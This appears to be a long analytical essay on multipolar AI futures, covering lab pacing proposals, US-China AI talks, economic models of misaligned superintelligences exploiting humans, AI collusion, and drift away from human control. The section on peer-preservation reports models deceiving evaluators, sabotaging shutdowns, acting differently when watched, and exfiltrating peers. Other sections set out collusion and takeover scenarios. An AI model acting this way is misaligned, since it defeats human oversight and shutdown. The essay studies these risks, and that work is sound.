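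In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI essay that contains the proposal, Altman and Brockman say that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, so they want the rivals to keep competing but agree on a shared pace. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. An obedient system could therefore fail the third test, because its owners wouldn't understand enough to know when to give it a different order.

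They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower (better) scores tend to be more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the company's scores as far back as GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories each commit not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

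Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, answered within days. On 4 December its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values the score as a research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The score describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do things like solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable in that later stage.

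This looks like the start of a negotiation between rivals. Each side has shown the other figures that it would normally keep secret, and they are arguing about what to count, but they haven't agreed on anything yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how.

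The hardest part of an agreement between rivals may be checking that each side keeps it. In November the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for a company in a race, but it means that the evidence a rival would need before trusting an agreement may also be the evidence that helps it win. Trusted inspectors who see everything and publish only their conclusions could solve part of this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal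 risk teams. A competitor would still have to trust the inspectors' conclusions, which a hostile government might not do.

Governments have also started to talk. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he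 wanted to preserve the American lead.

The incident channel still lacks detail. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum safety rules and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit, and analysts quoted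 in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to strain relations.

The most concrete result concerns weapons. Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries keep to this, each decision will still involve at least one person who could refuse. One officer, probably chosen for loyalty and with a few minutes to decide, is a much weaker check than an army of people who might not turn up, but a stronger one than obedient AI systems would provide by themselves.

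A bargain can also harm people who had no part in making it. Two leaders who agree not to interfere in each other's affairs may promise to send back each other's dissidents.

### Refuge, and life under the worst faction

People who can't influence their own government may still be able to leave for another country, which is possible only because there are several powers. AI can make leaving harder. A government with an AI system on every camera and phone can detect an escape while people are still planning it. The countries that might take them in also have less reason to do so if machines already do most of the work. During the Cold War, states valued defecting physicists highly, but a state with a superhuman AI physicist has less need for them.

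Leaving a country might become easier in one respect. East Germany built the Berlin Wall largely because it was losing so many workers. A dictator who doesn't need workers may be content to let them go, though probably not the ones who know his secrets. By the same logic, he won't reform to persuade people to stay.

Friederich considers the objection that rival factions keep one another in check. If several operators have aligned AGI, some may build a totalitarian state at home, but others can take a different path and limit how far the dictators' power extends. He doubts that this balance would be stable, and thinks it might make military use of AGI more likely.

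Even a stable balance would do little for the people who live under the worst faction. Suppose one of the six states is a brutal dictatorship with an obedient AI system, and the other five are decent. The five can protect their own citizens by stopping the dictator from invading. But to free his citizens, they would have to overrule him inside his own borders, and in a multipolar world no power can overrule the others. North Korea's neighbours and their allies have kept it from conquering anyone since 1953, but this has not made its people freer.

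The citizens of that state are still better off than they would be if the same dictator ruled the world. Some may escape, and the rest may learn from smuggled radios that people elsewhere live differently. But while the dictatorship lasts, they have no control over the AI and little leverage over the dictator, because the dictator doesn't need their work.

Outsiders can sometimes bargain on behalf of people who have nothing to offer their rulers. From the 1960s until 1989, West Germany paid East Germany, which needed hard currency, to release more than 33,000 political prisoners. A similar deal might be possible with a dictator who needed foreign chips for his AI, if a neighbouring country cared enough about his citizens to pay.

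## What people can still do among rival misaligned systems

If none of the six systems obeys its government, elections may continue, but the winners will command nothing important. People can influence the systems only by offering or withholding something. West Germany could buy the freedom of East German prisoners because East Germany needed hard currency. People in this world would likewise need to have something that at least one of the systems would trade for.

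Some writers think people would have it. Their argument has five premises:

1. A system that fails to learn people's goals ends up with other goals, which probably differ from those of the other misaligned systems.
2. Systems with different goals want the same land, energy and computer chips, so they compete.
3. People have things that help in this competition, such as labour, mines, factories and knowledge of the places where they live.
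4. People can take these things away from a system that treats them badly and offer them to one that treats them better.
5. The systems won't agree among themselves to stop competing for people.

If all five premises are true, a system that abuses people will lose them to a rival, so each system has a selfish reason to treat people tolerably. The first premise fails if most systems are copies of one model with one goal. The other four need more examination.

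A related plan applies earlier, while people still run the systems. Thane Ruthenis describes it in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* before arguing against it. Developers who trust none of their systems could have them supervise one another. A system has no loyalty to the one it supervises, and the developers choose where and how each system runs, so they can arrange many situations in which a system benefits from siding with people. Unlike these developers, the citizens of the six states can't reward a system or shut it down, so they depend entirely on what the systems want from them.

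### When it pays to take only a little

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works out when a misaligned superintelligence would spare people for its own benefit. His example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and gives no weight to their welfare.

If a government can still punish the system, and people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, the system buys its zinc. Thompson then considers a system that is too strong for anyone to punish but has equally strong neighbours. Each system can take whatever it likes from the people in its own territory, but nothing from the other systems. If a system steals all the zinc, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory, but they stay if it takes only some.

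Four quantities determine which the system prefers. Treating each round of the game as a year:

- S is what the system gets in the year it steals everything.
- T is what it gets in each year of skimming.
- s is what it gets in each year after people have fled.
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It is the value today of one unit of zinc that arrives in a year, so a more patient system has a higher δ.

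Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the system will skim when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the system gives up this year by not stealing everything, and the left-hand side is what it would lose if people fled, discounted for the delay.

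If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 6, so the system skims if δ is at least 0.75. At 0.75, skimming and stealing are both worth 16. At 0.9, skimming is worth 40 and stealing 28, while at 0.5 skimming is worth 8 and stealing 12.

A discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to an interest rate of 33 percent a year, and few human investors are that impatient. Thompson expects AI systems to be more patient than people because they have no natural lifespan and can keep backups of themselves.

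Even the good outcome is rather bleak. The system never pays for its zinc, because it always gets more by skimming than it would by trading. People's leverage limits how much they lose but gives them no say in anything else the system does.

### What rivals add

Thompson also considers a single system with no rivals, whose subjects have nowhere else to go. Stealing everything still reduces its later income, because people who have been robbed of everything have little reason to produce more. He calls the milder option "taxing" instead of "skimming", but the condition for choosing it is the same: δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. A sufficiently patient monopolist therefore also leaves people enough to keep working.

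Rivals change the outcome when the ruler is impatient. Suppose that people lose 4 units a year to skimming, 10 to complete robbery, and 6 if they flee and live under a rival. These numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Thompson's ranking.

| | Patient ruler | Impatient ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals to flee to** | People lose 4 every year. | People lose 10 in the first year and 6 in every later year. |
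| **No rivals** | People lose 4 every year. | People lose 10 every year. |

So rivalry adds only a refuge from a ruler that has already robbed its people. This is worth having, but it is much less than the hopeful argument seems to imply.

Rivalry could also change the threshold, in either direction. If everyone can leave, s might fall from 2 to 0, and the system would then skim at any δ of at least 0.6, so easy escape makes robbery less attractive. But if a milder neighbour forces the system to skim 3 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.875, because a system that skims less has less to lose by robbing people.

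Rivals can make a ruler less patient, too. A system that cares equally about every year, but thinks it has a 30 percent chance each year of losing its territory to a neighbour, will value next year's zinc at 0.7 times this year's. That is below the threshold of 0.75, so it will steal. A secure monopolist doesn't face this risk. Fast growth has a similar effect. If a system can double its resources every year by investing them, a unit of zinc today becomes two next year, and its discount factor is effectively 0.5.

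Thompson recognises part of this problem. He considers a system that gets only one chance to take anything, which he suggests might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same people's zinc. Such a system has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offering to produce more if the system pays in advance. Let E be what the system gets from this trade, I what it gets by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β its discount factor for the wait until the zinc arrives. The system pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If trade is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, β must be at least 0.6.

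The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Nobody has to organise a strike, because anyone who produces a surplus expects to lose it and so has a reason to stop at subsistence. People also do better in this case than under a patient ruler that skims their output, because they get paid, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest of his scenarios.

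But this works only if people can choose how much to produce. A system that can watch and punish every worker could force them to work. Thompson argues that even a slave-owning AI would avoid pointless cruelty and would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output. Human slave owners didn't always find that providing these things raised output. On many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, deaths outnumbered births and the owners bought replacements from the slave ships, so their interest in future harvests did little to protect the people they enslaved.

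Some researchers hope to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals, because a system that doesn't care about the distant future has less reason to seize power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses the model to warn that if such a system became powerful anyway, it would steal everything. Developers would have to weigh a smaller chance of a takeover against a worse ruler if a takeover happened.

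### Whether anyone wants what people produce

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is impatient. But his ranking of the payoffs rules out the possibility that a territory is worth more to the system without people in it.

In the example, the territory yields 4 a year with people and 2 after they have gone. If the system could get 5 a year by filling the empty land with machines, the threshold would be (10 − 4)/(10 − 5) = 1.2. No discount factor can be that high, so even the most patient system would steal. Patience would make things worse for people, because a patient system would put more weight on the years when machines could use the land.

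Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc more efficiently than people do, but its computing power may be worth more in designing spacecraft, in which case it should leave the mining to people.

This argument is correct but incomplete, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a worker's output covers the cost of keeping the worker alive. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the invention of the tractor. But the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because the oats and pasture had better uses. A superintelligence could also build simple mining machines that don't use up its best computing power.

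The third premise therefore holds only for a limited time. Early on, the systems may depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, so a threat to stop work could give people real bargaining power. They will have less once robots can do those jobs. A rival may need people a little longer than a monopolist would, since a system at war might want all the workers it can get, but it might also want to use the farmland that feeds them for solar panels.

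Thompson briefly discusses a system that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might poison their air or water while pursuing its own projects. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer, since by assumption the system has no use for anything they have.

### Whether people can leave

A refuge is useful only to people who can reach it. In Thompson's example, people move part of their zinc production from one territory to another, but a family can't take a mine or a smelter across a border. Refugees arrive with little besides their skills, and the new ruler may have no use for them.

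Rulers who lose workers to their neighbours also have a reason to stop the workers from leaving. In fifteenth-century Russia, peasants could change landlords around St George's Day in late November, after the harvest. Landlords competed for them, and the richer ones could offer better terms. The poorer landlords complained, and over the next century and a half the state suspended the right to move, then ended it. The law code of 1649 let landlords recover runaway peasants no matter how long ago they had fled. The landlords remained rivals in most other ways, but they had stopped competing for peasants.

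Russian landowners had a tsar to make them return each other's runaway serfs, and six equally strong AI systems would have no such enforcer. But a treaty to return runaways is easier to keep than most, because each system can see whether the others are sending people back. Each would give up a few refugees and protect its hold on the people it already controls.

People also need to know which system rules more mildly. In Thompson's model they see exactly what each system does every year, but in the world of the six states the systems control most of the news, and a harsh one might advertise itself as a haven. Letters from earlier refugees would help if the systems let the letters through.

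### Whether the systems will deal with each other instead

Thompson says that if the systems collude, people are in the same position as under a monopolist. Any difference rivalry makes to people in his model therefore depends on the assumption that the systems won't agree to stop competing for them.

Ruthenis thinks rival misaligned systems will reach agreements with one another, even if they hate each other. The essay mentions exotic ways to do this, such as inspecting each other's code, hiding messages in ordinary text or merging into a successor system that serves all their goals. But its main argument is that strong parties can negotiate with one another far more quickly and precisely than with weak ones, so their agreements tend to leave the weak ones out.

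The essay illustrates this with a story about two industrial nations, old enemies, that arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe knows where the resources are, so he offers to guide each side. He passes a few secrets between them, and finally promises one side that he will lead the other into a trap in return for protection. The offer is good, and that side seriously considers it.

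But the two nations meet each other much more often than they meet him. They share a history and a diplomatic language, and each soon works out that he has been talking to both. When he makes one of them an offer, that nation hints at it during negotiations to win a concession from its enemy. The enemy then makes a better offer, perhaps a concession in a trade dispute the tribe has never heard of, and the tribesman isn't there to improve his own. The two nations agree to divide his land, even though they still hate each other.

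With AI systems, the difference could be much greater. Two systems might draft, compare and revise a thousand versions of a treaty while a human delegation reads the first page. They can also offer each other more than people can offer them. As Ruthenis puts it, people might promise a system a few extra paperclips for good behaviour while another system offers it a star.

Colonial history is more mixed than the story. One reader replied that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, that different peoples took different sides, and that their choice of ally mattered. He argued that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides, and the reader conceded that they generally hadn't.

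The Iroquois confederacy is a better example for the hopeful side. From 1701 it stayed officially neutral between the British and the French in North America, and for roughly half a century it received gifts, trade and respect from both. This worked because the confederacy had warriors and held land between the two empires. It was the weaker party, but it also had faster communications, because its diplomats were nearby while letters to and from London and Paris took weeks or months to cross the ocean. Rival AI systems would communicate faster than people, so the Iroquois success supports Ruthenis's explanation even though it goes against the story.

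The arrangement also required two empires. After France gave up Canada in 1763, the Iroquois could no longer threaten to side with the French. Similarly, no European power in the region was willing to back the Cherokee when the United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s.

### The coalition without people in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, expects superintelligences to form a natural coalition that excludes people. There may well be a balance of power, but only among the machines. Each member of the coalition can model how the others think and can cooperate on the condition that they cooperate too. People can't model a superintelligence well enough to join. If they could, he says, they could make a reliable bargain with one and wouldn't need to play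 several off against each other.

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, answered with an analogy to the legal system. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the system mostly works for the clients. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said nobody has solved the problem of building an AI that wouldn't want to either.

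The analogy seems to favour Yudkowsky. A defence lawyer who betrays a client risks losing her licence, because outsiders such as judges and bar associations can take it away. No outsider has that power over the six systems. D'Angelo, however, doubted that the systems would bother to kill everyone, since they could stop people from building competitors by much milder means. People excluded from the coalition would lose their leverage whether or not they were also killed.

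Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks writers who dismiss a promising approach to safety because smart entities will collude need something close to a theorem, which they don't have. He also doubts that highly capable AI has to consist of entities with long-term goals. In his view, people could use systems that each do a limited task, such as designing a part or looking for flaws in a plan, and use the results to build strong defences before anything more dangerous exists. Yudkowsky accepted that people might get fairly weak systems not to cooperate, but asked what they could do with those systems that would stop stronger ones from arriving six months later.

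Other readers suggested more specific ways to prevent collusion. One pointed out that if twenty systems conspire and one confesses, people will shut down the other nineteen, so each has a strong reason to confess first. Another drew on software engineering to propose systems that receive a small task, answer it and forget it. Such a system would have little opportunity to plot because it wouldn't know who was asking, what had happened a moment earlier or whether anyone was watching.

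*Sticky Collusion* (2026) offers some experimental support for the second idea. Pairs of language-model agents checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and the reward favoured approving the work anyway. After the researcher told them the reward had stopped, the pairs still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56 to 100 percent of episodes. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time, but a partial memory often kept it going.

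The study also suggests that people can't rely on a newcomer to break up a cartel. Simple pricing programs stop colluding when they face a new rival. But when the researcher replaced one of two colluding language-model agents, the remaining one kept approving unchecked work in most cases. The newcomer joined in only when the reward was in place, and collusion then formed again even if the newcomer was a different model. However, these agents had little to gain by betraying each other, unlike two systems fighting over territory.

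All of these remedies require people to be in charge, because they must control the hardware a system runs on to wipe its memory, shut it down for conspiring or restrict it to small tasks. The remedies give developers good reason to think about collusion now, but people living under six disobedient systems can't use any of them.

### Allies of convenience and allies of another kind

The reader who disputed the colonial story also thought Ruthenis had argued against the wrong position. He doubted that all the systems would be completely misaligned. Some would probably be partly aligned with people, and caring somewhat about human welfare would give them an obvious basis for an alliance. The rest would form an opposing alliance with nothing in common except the enemy. He compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. In his view, the democracies could trust one another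 because they all answered to their citizens, while the dictatorships would have turned on each other if they had won.

This is probably the best reply to Ruthenis and Yudkowsky, but it changes the assumptions. In a world with partly aligned systems, people no longer depend only on selling their labour, because some of the powers want them to do well. The 10 percent thought experiment is about how many such systems there would be. If all six systems are fully misaligned, none of them would join this alliance.

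The wartime comparison also gives cause for concern. The Soviet Union fought on the winning side, but Stalin's government was not answerable to its citizens. Britain and France went to war over Poland in 1939, yet by 1945 the Allies had accepted Soviet control of it because they needed Stalin's armies. An alliance that includes friendly AI systems might win and still hand over some people to keep an ally it needs.

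Even two completely misaligned systems might conflict in ways that help people. One might need a healthy human workforce while the other needs the land those workers live on. The first would then defend people for its own reasons, as an empire might defend a tribe that supplied it with furs. People could encourage this by making themselves as useful as possible to the system that needs them most, but they could lose its protection if it found a better source of labor.

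### Do present AI systems protect one another?

Experiments on current models offer a little evidence about whether AI systems side with each other. The best-known study is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by a team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. It tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two versions of Google's Gemini 3, two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Developers have since replaced several with much stronger models.

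In each experiment, a model worked for a fictional company, either assessing another AI model or managing the files that contained it. If the first model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The researchers never asked the first model to prevent this. They only let it learn how the two models had interacted in the past.

All eight models sometimes protected another model by giving false assessments, interfering with its shutdown, behaving properly only when they thought someone was watching, or trying to save a copy of it. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro tried to save a copy of its peer in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing to do the task, calling the shutdown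 unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

The models also protected peers with a record of being uncooperative, though much less often than they protected trusted partners. This is the result most relevant to rival systems. Having a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials on average when it had a peer, and in 1 percent when it didn't.

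Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why this happens. The paper lists several possible causes, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. Fortune (2026) quotes the team's suggestion that it might even be something "resembling AI solidarity". But Yujin Potter, a co-author, later said that the term "peer-preservation" describes only what the models did, not their motives.

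Critics offered less dramatic explanations. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says he would expect such behaviour from models trained on human writing, because people tend to protect each other. Others suspected that the models had recognised the company as fictional and acted accordingly. Song's team tested one newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the software that businesses use to run AI agents, and the model still often tried to save its peer. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of the test software, though the situation was still invented.

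Other researchers repeated the experiments with five of the models. The models again protected their peers, usually more when the two had worked well together, but some rates differed considerably from the original results, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. In a new version of the test, the peer was a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment. The models protected the human about as much as they protected another AI. If that result holds up, the behaviour looks like a general reluctance to get a colleague into trouble rather than machines taking sides against people.

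In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five newer models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. If powerful systems behaved the same way, they might form several blocs, each built around one developer's models, and people could still try to play the blocs off against each other. Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less to do so, which suggests that its concern might not last in a conflict over something valuable.

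AI agents have also cooperated outside invented scenarios. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately, coordinated without permission over several days. At least one agent thought another's actions were malicious and refused to take part. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported cases, documented by METR, in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the group. But agents from one developer working on similar tasks are more like colleagues than rivals. Anthropic researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions in the same software project, and warned that agents in such conditions can quickly turn to sabotage.

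We can infer little from this about superintelligent systems with goals of their own. The models in the peer-preservation study gave up little by protecting a peer, whereas a coalition has to hold even when one member could gain a great deal by betraying the others. In one family of models, the larger versions generally protected peers less than the smaller ones, so the tendency may not grow with ability. Ruthenis's two nations divide the tribe's land because both gain from it, and they don't need to like each other to do so. An experiment that measures how kindly models treat each other can't test for cooperation based on mutual gain.

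The study matters more for the plan to have AI systems supervise each other while people still run them. Many companies already use one model to check another's work. Song warned that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if the checking model won't report its peer's failures. That could happen whether the model acts out of solidarity, imitates human habits or has a confused idea of harm.

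## How human-directed systems can come to escape direction

A world of obedient AI systems could become a world of disobedient ones without a coup or a theft. Each company or government might gradually relax control over its own system because its rivals had done so. If this is likely, the human-directed world is only a stage on the way to the misaligned one, and leaders' leverage in it won't last. Writers disagree about how likely it is, partly because they use "aligned" in different ways.

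### The Production Web

The best-known story of such a drift is in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, software firms start selling "management assistants", programs that study a company's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find the program can manage their staff for them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the program spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

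The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form what Critch calls the production web, a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops a version of the program that can write software, including better versions of the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

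For a while people live well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find human banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so auditors lose the records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Competition law doesn't help, because it targets harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals leave out human survival, nobody can shut the factories down, because they are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of which the machines need.

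Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until the strict countries give way. The ending stays the same because competition drives the process regardless of who takes each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company's system may therefore achieve little, because a competitor will take over its part.

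### The board that stopped checking

In a later discussion with Christiano and others, Critch described the moment when a company stops serving its owners, which the story doesn't show.

At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its decisions. But the meetings slow the company down, and rival boards have begun to skip theirs, so the directors tell the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards kept meeting, but they fail to arrange this, and antitrust law may even forbid them to try.

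A cabinet could give up direction of its air defences even if the system obeys every order. If a rival's drones react in seconds, waiting for a minister's approval may lose the battle, so the cabinet tells the system to act without approval.

### Why would an aligned firm abandon its shareholders?

Christiano found the story hard to believe unless the systems were misaligned from the start. An aligned firm would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as any other. Competition may force it to invest heavily, but that doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Christiano asked which decision would take the proceeds away from the shareholders if every machine in the firm was trying to benefit them. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. And if the machines can secure their own electricity while food and oxygen run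 short, aligned ones would work just as hard to secure food and oxygen.

His other objection is that looking after people costs too little to decide any competition. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 percent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimates that the group's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. That is slightly too pessimistic. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the group keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 percent, of its original share. But the result depends heavily on the reinvestment rate, and a group that reinvested only half its income would keep about 1 percent.

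Critch accepts that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thinks it could take a lot early on, when companies are still racing to automate. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, so he doesn't class his systems as either aligned or misaligned, and he thinks nearly perfect alignment can lead to quite different results from perfect alignment. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of being what the board would want, there is practically no chance that a million decisions in a row all will be. This is correct, but a firm can survive many bad decisions if somebody notices and reverses them, so the danger comes from small errors combined with fewer checks.

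Small departures from alignment can also add up across systems. One reader imagined systems that care mostly about people, giving human values a weight of 0.9 and their own control of resources a weight of 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty such systems can each grab resources from the others. A grab adds 5 to the system's control and takes 0.5 from human welfare. This changes the system's weighted score by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.05, so every system grabs, whatever the others do. The grabs cancel out, so no system gains control, but human welfare falls by 10, which leaves every system worse off by its own standards.

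Critch calls such outcomes bargaining failures because the boards want the same thing but fail to agree on it. He therefore thinks an additional researcher would do more good by working on how AI-assisted companies and countries can reach agreements than by making individual systems more obedient.

### Whether aligned systems would make the bargain themselves

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, doubted that the two problems are separate. If people have AI systems that are really trying to help them, they can ask those systems to design the agreements. The systems also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if there is some chance the others will do the same. In the example of the twenty systems, any competent negotiator would notice that everyone gains from a rule against grabbing.

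Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, made the same point about governments. A few countries and companies control most of the world's AI, and governments already regulate companies and fight wars over much less than human extinction. If governments' AI systems were honest, they would tell leaders that the race was going to kill everyone, including them. Shulman thinks the leaders would then stop the race, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying each other. He also thinks that aligning each system reasonably well with its own principal would remove most of the risk.

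Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. He thought the drift might be too gradual to prompt leaders to meet. Within one country, a business culture that values output above everything speeds up the economy slightly. By the time a rival country feels threatened, the first country's leaders have little power to restrain that culture, and the rival then copies it.

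Another participant suggested that honest systems could also be incompetent. Leaders might hand over military decisions to systems that excel at other things, wrongly assuming those systems are also good at deterrence. The systems might recommend automatic threats in good faith, and a crisis could then trigger them and start a war that moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to get this job should be able to forecast such a war. That may be true, but generals have trusted overconfident staff plans before, and in 1914 mobilisation timetables left very little time to reconsider.

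### A dispute about facts and a dispute about a word

A system might keep its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Christiano calls this a standard example of misalignment, while Critch calls such a system highly but imperfectly aligned. They agree about what the system does, so this part of their dispute is about terminology. For comparing the two worlds, it matters more whether the board could bring back the meetings and have the system comply. The system is still largely human-directed as long as the board can do this, and it has escaped direction once the board can't, even if its goals haven't changed since it was installed.

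The factual disagreements are about how strong the pressure is and who could resist it. One is about how much work it takes to check a system. A company gains little by skipping a review that a small team can finish in a couple of days, but it will be much more tempted to skip a proper review if that takes nearly as much work as training the system did.

Critch and Christiano also disagree about whether firms that care only about output have any real advantage. Critch thinks these firms will cooperate well with each other because they share a simple goal. Christiano asked for an example, using American and Chinese makers of a product he called widgets. He argued that an American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would lose money and be weeded out by competition. The firm would do better to sell its methods for as much as possible, which would also benefit America. Critch didn't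 give an example that answered this, and his claim about cooperation is probably the weakest point in his story.

But shareholders can lose in a simpler way. As one reader pointed out, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own. A system that pursues the share price exactly as instructed may harm the people who gave the instruction. Companies have long had this problem, and automation would speed it up.

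### When directed systems can hold their share

The argument so far applies when all the systems start out obedient. In a mixed world, people must also worry about rival systems that were never obedient. Suppose four of the six systems obey their governments and two don't. Whether the four keep their two-thirds of the power depends on whether Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The corresponding assumption is that people with similar resources and aligned AI could do whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, and decide later what to use it for. If this holds, people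 don't have to defeat the two misaligned systems to keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

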